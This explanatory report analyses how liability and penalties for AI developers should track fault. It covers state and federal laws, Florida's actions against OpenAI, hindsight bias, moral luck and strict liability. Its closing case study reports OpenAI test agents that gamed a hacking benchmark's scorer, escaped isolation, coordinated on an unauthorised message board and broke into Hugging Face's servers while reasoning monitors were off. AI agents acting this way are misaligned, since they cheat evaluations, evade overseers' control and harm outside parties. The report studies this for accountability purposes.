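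Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, offered a similar bargain for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors. Developers that published technical documentation would be immune from civil suits over the tools' errors, but not over recklessness or wilful misconduct. This is easier to defend than the Illinois shield, because an injured patient might still be able to sue the doctor. But if the doctor had no realistic way to notice the error, the immunity would leave her to take the blame for a fault in the model.

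### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI because Ikner had used ChatGPT before the attack (WFSU, 2026). A criminal investigation followed on 21 April 2026.

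According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun to use, what ammunition it took and when he would find the most people on campus. Uthmeier added that if a person had been on the other end, his prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal.

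The comparison with a person is less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. But Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have consciously intended the crime to happen, so a shop assistant who explains which ammunition fits a pistol isn't guilty of murder just because the customer later kills somebody.

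The assistant's position would be much worse if the customer also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Ikner asked ChatGPT that question, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. But the law does not recognize ChatGPT as having a mind, and if no OpenAI employee saw the conversation before the attack, it is hard to see who at the company could have intended the shooting.

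Uthmeier acknowledged he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last phrase describes negligence, which isn't enough to make somebody an accomplice to murder. The state's subpoenas asked for OpenAI's policies on threats of violence and on reporting crimes, and for charts of its management on three dates. Those documents could show who was responsible for the policies, but probably not whether anyone knew about Ikner.

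The evidence of specific knowledge looks stronger in a Canadian case, an attack in British Columbia that killed eight people in February 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NPR, OpenAI's systems had flagged posts by the alleged attacker, and staff considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI had banned the account, but the user opened another. If the report is accurate, people at the company had reason to worry about this particular user. The ban counts in OpenAI's favour. Its decision not to alert the police counts against it, though how heavily depends on how alarming the posts were at the time.

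Uthmeier later widened the investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026, and Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

### Florida's lawsuit

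On 1 June 2026 Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts, including strict liability, negligence, gross negligence and fraud. Four of the ten rely on the state's consumer protection statute, and one is for public nuisance.

A state normally pleads several grades of fault because it can't be sure which it can prove. But the complaint often blurs knowledge with negligence by alleging that OpenAI "knew or should have known" something. Even the fraud count alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT isn't safe for teenagers.

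The consumer statute has the same flaw. It allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but it counts a violation as "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A careless company can therefore count as wilful, which it could not under the Justice Department's policy on digital assets. Comparing penalties across AI cases requires checking what "wilful" means in each law.

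The number of violations could also affect the penalty more than the degree of fault. If a court counted each of a million Florida users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, however careless or deliberate OpenAI had been. But the statute allows a court to waive the penalty if the company has already compensated the people it injured.

Some of the state's most serious allegations concern Altman personally. The state alleges that he pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review, and that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged. Proof of this would be a strong aggravating factor, because it would show that the decision came from the top of the company.

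The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT despite believing it could cause human extinction. This is weaker evidence of blame, because a general fear about AI doesn't show that they knew of a specific flaw in ChatGPT.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate private suit over the university shooting, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That would be a good answer to an accusation that it knowingly helped him, but it is less complete against a negligence claim, because OpenAI could have foreseen that some user would plan a shooting even if it could not have known which one.

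In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would be meant to prevent future harm, so it depends much less on OpenAI's blameworthiness than a penalty does.

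### Florida's proposal for a new crime

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes a system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A convicted company could have to pay fines, compensate victims and accept a court-appointed monitor. It could also have to suspend its business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

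Uthmeier's office didn't specify what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent. The bill had not been drafted when Uthmeier announced it, and the legislature won't consider it before March 2027 unless there is a special session.

State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* (2026) summarises the proposal as making a business liable if its system is "involved in a crime". Taken literally, that would be strict liability, so even years of careful testing could only reduce the sentence. American courts have accepted strict criminal liability mainly for regulatory offences with light penalties, which would not include suspending a company's business.

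Uthmeier may mean something narrower. At the same press conference, he said his office was asking about executives' involvement, including "What intentionality was there?" and how much they had known about the crimes. But a law that required the company to intend the crime would add little to existing law on aiding and abetting.

Recklessness would be a better requirement. It would cover a company that knew its chatbot was helping people plan attacks and refused to make an available fix, but not one that took reasonable precautions and was surprised by something new. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482*, a bill on companion chatbots, had a similar threshold. It provided for liability for knowing or reckless violations and gave companies a chance to correct them.

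"Practical control" is a reasonable test of who could have prevented the harm, but it can't replace a mental state requirement. A clinic might be able to change its booking assistant's safety settings without suspecting that the current ones are dangerous. "Distribute" is broader still and could cover an app store that never saw the developer's test results.

### How the laws compare

| Law or proposal | Part of the wrong | Full defence | Affects the penalty |
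|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Probably intent or negligence | – | Intent or negligence, precautions, self-reporting, cooperation, repair |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | – | Gravity and duration, commitments made |
| California SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, failing to report | Good faith, for reasonable statements about risk | Severity of the violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach of similar duties | – | Earlier violations |
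| Texas AI law | Intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Discovery through testing or recognised risk management, or repair within 60 days | Whether the violation can be put right |
| Illinois SB 3444 (as proposed) | – | No intent or recklessness, plus published safety reports | – |
| Federal RISE Act (as proposed) | – | No recklessness or wilful misconduct, plus published documentation | – |
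| Florida consumer statute | Unfair or deceptive conduct | – | What the company knew or should have known, compensation already paid |
| Florida criminal proposal | A system's part in a crime, with the mental state undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

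## Can blame be judged fairly once the harm is known?

Most of these laws require officials to decide how careful a developer was or what it should have known. They usually do so after something has gone wrong, and knowing the result can distort their judgment. Even a judge without this bias has to decide whether it should matter that the harm happened.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once you know it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if you know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Suppose engineers reasonably estimate that a model has a 2% chance of failing, and it fails. A judge with hindsight bias thinks the engineers should have estimated 20%. A judge with outcome bias accepts the 2% but still thinks worse of the release than if the model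 hadn't failed.

Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and prevent a possible flood costing $1 million. The students had to apply a formula from Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case. Under this formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Hiring the operator therefore made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

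Some students played members of a planning committee before any flood. The others played jurors in a trial, and heard nearly the same evidence, but also learned that the city hadn't hired an operator, that a loose barge and ice had dammed the river at the bridge, and that the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The jurors were told to judge the probability as it stood when the city made its decision.

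Of the planners, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half the jurors heard the judge warn them about hindsight and tell them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

The experiment was small, the jurors didn't deliberate together, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case, which may have widened the gap. The result also doesn't prove that the planners were right, because, as Kamin and Rachlinski concede, people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. AI developers who have never seen a disaster may likewise underestimate the risk of one.

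Hindsight bias is well established. Blank, Musch and Pohl, in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 150 articles and book chapters on the subject since 1975, and two meta-analyses. Giroux, Coburn and colleagues (2016), in *Hindsight bias and law*, identified five areas of law that it affects, including medical malpractice and patents.

Hindsight can bias professional judges too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

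The evidence for outcome bias is also good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Participants read about a man who had a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Those who learned the operation had failed rated the decision to operate much worse than those who learned it had succeeded, by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

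### What helps against hindsight

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, on what reduces the effect of a known outcome on blame. In the main story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on refurbishing her workers' kitchens. When participants read that a flood then killed three people, they thought this had been more likely all along, and so considered her more negligent and more to blame.

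Asking participants to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Showing them both possible endings before telling them which one had happened helped more. An expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5% helped most. Participants who heard that estimate judged the farmer about equally negligent whether or not anyone had died. They still wanted to punish her more if people had died, but the difference was about half as large.

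A court could also consult an expert in an AI case, but a new model has no equivalent of decades of river records, and the expert will probably have heard about the accident. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving experts only what the defendant knew at the time, though they admit this won't work in a famous case. A court might get round this by giving experts the anonymised release files of several models and asking which looked most dangerous.

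Hindsight makes one warning stand out from the rest. Suppose a safety team raises 300 concerns before a release and the engineers investigate the 40 that look worst. A year later, one of the other 260 comes true. In court it will look like a clear warning that the company ignored, but to judge the company fairly, the court should ask how serious that concern looked before the release compared with the others.

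*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer who ignores "discoverable risk signals" is in a weaker position than the tugs' owner, who had merely failed to get a radio. That is right if the signal was prominent, but an investigator who knows what went wrong can discover signals that nobody could reasonably have picked out beforehand.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant to fault, however. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* points out that judges often have to decide whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of the decision, and that they do so inconsistently. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious failure, while the other half are careless and have a 9% chance. If all you know about a developer is that its model failed, the chance that it was careless rises from 50% to 90%. But if you have already read its complete test records and found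 them excellent, the failure should barely change your estimate of how careful it was. A court should therefore give the outcome more weight when the records are missing or unreliable.

### Two developers, one accident

Suppose two laboratories release models that recommend drug doses. Both skip the same test to save two weeks, and each model has a 5% chance of causing a fatal overdose in its first year. One model kills a patient, but a routine update happens to remove the flaw from the other before it kills anyone.

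The two laboratories made the same choice with the same information, but most people's first reaction is to judge the first more harshly. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, following a pair of 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. In Williams's example, a painter based on Gauguin leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist, and our judgment of his choice depends on whether he does. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, contrasts such judgments with Immanuel Kant's view that a good will would "sparkle like a jewel" even if it achieved nothing. If people deserve blame only for what they control, luck shouldn't affect how much blame they deserve.

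The argument for punishing the laboratories equally is that a heavier penalty for one would wrongly imply that its choice was worse. Many people accept this when they compare two such cases directly. In another experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, participants compared two drivers who sped through an intersection, only one of whom hit another car. Most participants (86%) blamed the drivers equally, but only 48% thought they deserved the same punishment.

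Treating the two laboratories alike could mean being lenient with both or harsh with both. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) takes the harsher view that some reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter, whether or not anyone dies, because the driver accepted the risk of killing somebody.

There are also reasons to consider the outcome when assigning blame. Friedman, in *Moral Luck*, observes that a drunk driver who just missed a child may have been a little less drunk than one who hit a child. In real cases, unlike the invented one, the developer that avoided an accident may have taken some precaution that nobody recorded. Regulators also find it much easier to prove that a patient died than that one might have died.

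The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes another view, that the unlucky person is responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. This seems the best answer. The two laboratories made equally bad decisions, but the first is responsible for a death, so it owes the family compensation and an explanation, while the second owes nobody compensation.

The natural compromise is to base the penalty mainly on the risk created, as the English health and safety guideline does, and to handle compensation separately. This can also deter developers more effectively. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Fining every developer who makes such a release $5 million costs each of them as much, on average, as fining only the unlucky ones $100 million. But a developer with only $20 million can't pay more than that, so the larger fine would cost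 it just $1 million on average. The compromise therefore matters most for the gravest dangers, where the harm could far exceed what the developer owns. However, somebody has to estimate the probability of harm, and an accident will tend to push that estimate up.

### Near misses

If penalties depend on risk, a near miss deserves nearly the same penalty as an accident. But outcome bias makes a rushed release look like a good decision if nothing goes wrong, so the company's board may promote the manager who rushed it.

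A regulator that punished every near miss would soon stop hearing about them. If a nurse notices a fatal dose in time, only the hospital's staff and the developer may know, and a fine would give the developer a reason to keep quiet. Other companies may then miss the only warning they would have had.

Publicity doesn't seem to solve this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, an aviation-inspired public collection of AI failures meant to help developers avoid repeating them. The database contains little technical detail about what went wrong, so its main value so far has been to show how people respond to AI harm. Both the developer and the deployer are known in 71.5% of the incidents, but a response was no more likely when there was a known company to hold accountable.

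### Just culture

Aviation addresses the reporting problem with what safety specialists call a "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who behave recklessly. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others and removed the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

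David Marx, an American safety consultant, popularised a test with three categories, which would also work inside an AI company:

| Behaviour | Usual response | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: a slip or lapse | Console the person and improve the system | An engineer loads the wrong settings file, which turns off a safety filter |
| At-risk behaviour: a short cut whose danger the person didn't see or thought justified | Coach the person and remove the reason for the short cut | Night staff mute a monitor because nearly all its alerts are false |
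| Recklessness, in the criminal law's sense | Discipline the person | A manager turns off the monitor before a demonstration, knowing that it has just caught a real attack |

The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether similarly trained colleagues would have done the same in that situation. If most would have, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

Just culture overlaps with graded blame because both treat recklessness as worse than error. Just culture classifies conduct regardless of how much harm it causes, so the engineer's slip is still a slip if somebody dies. The two approaches conflict mainly over serious carelessness. A criminal court may punish a gross failure to notice a danger, whereas a safety manager might treat the same failure as a reason for retraining.

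Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote *Just Culture*, objects that the line between error and recklessness is a judgment someone makes, and it matters who makes it. Muting the monitor could look like an ordinary shortcut on a quiet night and like recklessness after a disaster. An employer also has an interest in judging the night staff reckless but not the executives who bought a bad monitor. An independent panel would be a better judge, but it would still need to guard against hindsight.

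Just culture also fits individuals much better than companies. It was developed to deal with mistakes by pilots and air traffic controllers, whereas a company that skips a test to save money does so deliberately. An AI regulator could therefore protect the engineer who reports a problem and still fine her employer for causing it.

If prosecutors can use the engineer's report against her, she may not write it, but if nobody can use it, victims may never find out what happened. A reasonable compromise is to bar anyone from using the report against her while letting investigators collect the underlying logs. The Justice Department gives full credit only to companies that name the people responsible, and that policy would also need an exception for people who reported their own honest mistakes.

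### Strict liability

Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, and hindsight bias has much less influence on its decision.

The economic argument for strict liability is that the developer may know of precautions no court would think of. Suppose it could spend $1 million on a new monitoring method that would prevent $3 million of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, it could safely skip the method if no outsider knew about it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so buying the method would save it $2 million on average.

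This argument is strongest for risks that only the developer can control, such as a flaw from training that customers can't see or fix. It is weaker for the clinic's booking assistant, because the software firm could easily have added a filter for urgent symptoms. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that full responsibility should fall on the party best able to prevent harm, but then assigns it to whoever deploys the model. Those can be different parties, since a small clinic that runs a downloaded model can't retrain it.

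As a commenter on the post points out, strict liability also largely removes the problem that careful testing creates evidence against the developer, because the developer pays for the harm whatever its files contain. It makes near misses safer to report too, because they cause no harm to pay for.

One objection is that strict liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Another commenter predicts that individuals would set up a limited company to hold the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, especially if insurers charged less for well-tested models, but insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

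Strict liability could also make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot does $50 million of good and $8 million of harm but earns its developer only $5 million. Strict liability would make the chatbot unprofitable, even though the public is better off with it.

Negligence rules can also make companies too cautious if courts apply them with hindsight. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled auditors who expect judges to have hindsight bias, and found they are likely to put in excessive effort. Capping the auditors' liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally didn't solve the problem in the model.

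The objection from desert is that people shouldn't suffer for harm that wasn't their fault. *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Simons, who calls strict criminal liability "a straightforward case of punishing the blameless". This is a powerful objection to punishment but not to compensation. A commenter on the forum post says a dog's owner can fairly owe the victim's medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself.

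Strict liability and graded blame can work together if strict liability determines compensation and blame determines punishment. The laboratory whose model killed a patient would pay the family without a dispute about fault, and a regulator would separately decide how large a fine the laboratory deserved for skipping the test. They conflict when a legislature applies strict liability to the crime itself, as Florida's proposal might, because a conviction condemns the company before anyone has considered its fault.

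Canato proposes a different kind of strict liability, outside the criminal law, for organisations that break technical, ethical or safety standards. An organisation could be liable even if nobody could link its failings directly to a particular harm. If the standards required the test that both laboratories skipped, both would be liable, whether or not harm followed. But regulators would first have to write good standards, and they would still need degrees of blame to distinguish an accidental breach from a cynical one.

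### Restorative justice

Canato also recommends restorative justice, in which victims, developers and regulators discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. The developer might explain how the error happened, apologise publicly and commit to specific changes. If its system had treated people unfairly, it might pay for work on biases in the training data. Canato presents this partly as an alternative to criminal trials, in which guilt may be too hard to prove.

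For the family of the patient who died, a full explanation might be worth more than a larger settlement with a confidentiality clause. But a meeting of this kind is hard to arrange when a model has slightly harmed thousands of people, and a company may treat it as public relations. Nor can the meeting replace a fine for a reckless developer, since a victim's forgiveness doesn't make the next release safer.

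The company's lawyers may also forbid a frank explanation while the family can still sue for negligence. Strict liability would help, because the company would owe compensation whether or not it was negligent and would lose less by admitting a mistake. A regulator could still use the admission to justify a larger fine, unless it had agreed beforehand to treat candour as cooperation.

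## How would these factors apply to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of the mitigating and aggravating factors because OpenAI published a long account, outside researchers investigated, and California sued. The suit is civil, and no court has found OpenAI at fault. Applying the factors shows how the method works and which facts are missing, but it doesn't produce a verdict.

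### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. They got onto the internet despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent it and searched other companies' computers for the answers.

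Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focuses on the week of the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

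The agents' motive was narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI says this effort was pointless because its version of the program didn't run the check they were trying to get past. METR's investigation explains the agents' behaviour well, but judging OpenAI depends more on what its managers knew, which was not the investigation's main subject.

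The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it found the agents on 19 July through one of its own security alerts. It publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it shipped.

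Dividing the blame is simpler here than in most AI incidents because OpenAI trained the model, ran it and set its task. It was the developer, operator and user, so it can't shift blame to a careless customer or a separate operator.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

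The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The second is public nuisance law, under which the state claims that OpenAI's testing is, in effect, a danger to the community at large.

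California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants OpenAI to repay money people lost and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

As in Florida's suit, the total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, but they could owe far more if it counted every customer who read a misleading statement. California law also requires the court to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, so degrees of blame could affect the penalty even though the case is civil.

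The complaint mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on informational websites, foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

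OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That description of the industry is well supported. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

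The reply is a reasonable objection to California's choice of defendant, but a weaker defense against blame. Following industry custom only partly mitigates blame, and a danger that every laboratory has seen is easier to foresee. The comparison would help OpenAI more if its competitors had tested similar models with the same precautions and nobody had seen a serious escape. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so those disclosures don't show what OpenAI should have expected in early July.

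Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta also rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI says "no human directed" the attack, but it can say this and still accept responsibility for the test.

Other states acted earlier. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the coalition's demands that OpenAI preserve its documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show the testing was safe. Alabama also sent OpenAI a subpoena.

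OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer to California's suit by early December 2026.

### The factors one by one

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI didn't carry out the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

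In the table, an "admission" is something OpenAI has said against its own interest, and a "statement" is something it has said in its favour. Admissions are usually more reliable. None of the entries is a court's finding.

| Factor | Main fact | Source and status | Which way it points | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | OpenAI deliberately ran the test with reduced safeguards | Admission by OpenAI | More blame if it also knew of a serious risk of escape | What the people who approved the test expected |
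| Earlier warnings | Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and let the test continue after an alert in June | Admissions by OpenAI, the second reported by Axios | More blame | Who heard about the warnings, and how serious they looked |
| Precautions | OpenAI isolated the test but didn't run its monitors on it | Admission by OpenAI | Isolation reduces blame, lack of monitoring increases it | Why the monitors weren't running |
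| Senior involvement | Leaders handling a July security incident didn't know about the message board | Statement by OpenAI | Less blame for them, if true | Who approved the test, and what the safety committee saw |
| Disclosure | OpenAI admitted its part two days after its own alert | Statement by OpenAI | Lower penalty | Whether OpenAI made the connection without Hugging Face's help |
| Cooperation | OpenAI gave the state little beyond public material | Allegation by the California Attorney General | Higher penalty, if true | The subpoenas and OpenAI's full replies |
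| Repair | OpenAI locked away the main model and now requires monitoring of similar tests | Statement by OpenAI | Lower penalty | Whether the new safeguards work, and whether Hugging Face received compensation |
| Harm done | The agents reached private code and data, but no tampered software shipped | OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's findings, through Axios and Dubach | Real but limited harm | What the break-in cost Hugging Face and its customers |
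| Harm risked | A future incident could endanger anything connected to the internet | Allegation by the California Attorney General | A more serious case | An independent estimate of the damage the agents could have done |

Accounts of the disclosure differ. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for coming forward.

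The most important factors are the earlier warnings, the precautions and the alleged lack of cooperation. The warnings and precautions will largely determine whether OpenAI was reckless, negligent or neither. Cooperation affects only the penalty, but the state and OpenAI disagree most directly about it.

### What the warnings showed, and to whom

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

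The decision to resume is probably the most important to investigate. Whoever made it knew at least that agents had just caused an outage, and perhaps that they had gained access they shouldn't have had. If that person also knew about the board and the internet access, resuming without closer supervision looks reckless. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in July didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If so, they didn't consciously disregard that danger, though the company may have been negligent in failing to tell them.

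A court could instead add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to assess a bank's knowledge this way. This approach stops a company from escaping liability by keeping information in separate departments. But it is a poor way to grade blame, because an organisation in which one team forgot to warn another is less culpable than one whose director heard from both teams and carried on.

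The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves open whether the company was reckless or negligent. In a later newsletter, Bonta made the harsher claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary of the same date says they "should have", which is much closer to admitting fault. To judge the June alert fairly, a court would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

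If OpenAI knew about many of the 80 losses of control before July, its position would resemble that of Marjorie Knoller, who kept walking her dogs after about 30 incidents. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, they would be weak evidence of what it knew when it resumed the tests. When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters more than the total. The definition also matters more, since "loss of control" could cover anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack on a hospital.

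### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI took some precautions. It ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them, which it says it had tested. The agents escaped by using previously unreported flaws in somebody else's software. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because unknown flaws are harder to guard against than known ones.

But OpenAI left out two kinds of protection, which should be judged differently. According to the first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), the company ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure maximum capability. The complaint treats this as a deliberate removal of safeguards, which is accurate but not very damaging by itself, because the filters would have interfered with the measurement.

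OpenAI could still have monitored the agents after removing the filters. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on this test. Monitoring the agents needn't have made them any less capable, so the reason for removing the filters doesn't explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI may have had another reason, such as cost, but it would have to be a good one to justify leaving a test of hacking ability unmonitored.

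OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this admission concerns the system OpenAI had in late August. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring of the behaviour seen in the attack, so the version available in early July might have done worse. Running the July version on the July records would test this.

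Under the English health and safety guideline, OpenAI's conduct could fit either medium or high culpability. The case for high culpability would be stronger if OpenAI's safety framework clearly required monitoring of this test and somebody knowingly skipped the monitoring. It would be weaker if the framework was unclear about internal research models and staff honestly thought isolation was enough.

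Giving a developer credit for testing is also less straightforward in this case, because the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI still deserves credit for wanting to know what its models could do, but it was responsible for running the test safely, just as a drug company studying side effects is responsible for looking after its volunteers.

### Cooperation with the state

OpenAI cooperated well with its victim. It helped Hugging Face investigate, gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders, and told other affected services what had happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and it published a long report with several damaging admissions.

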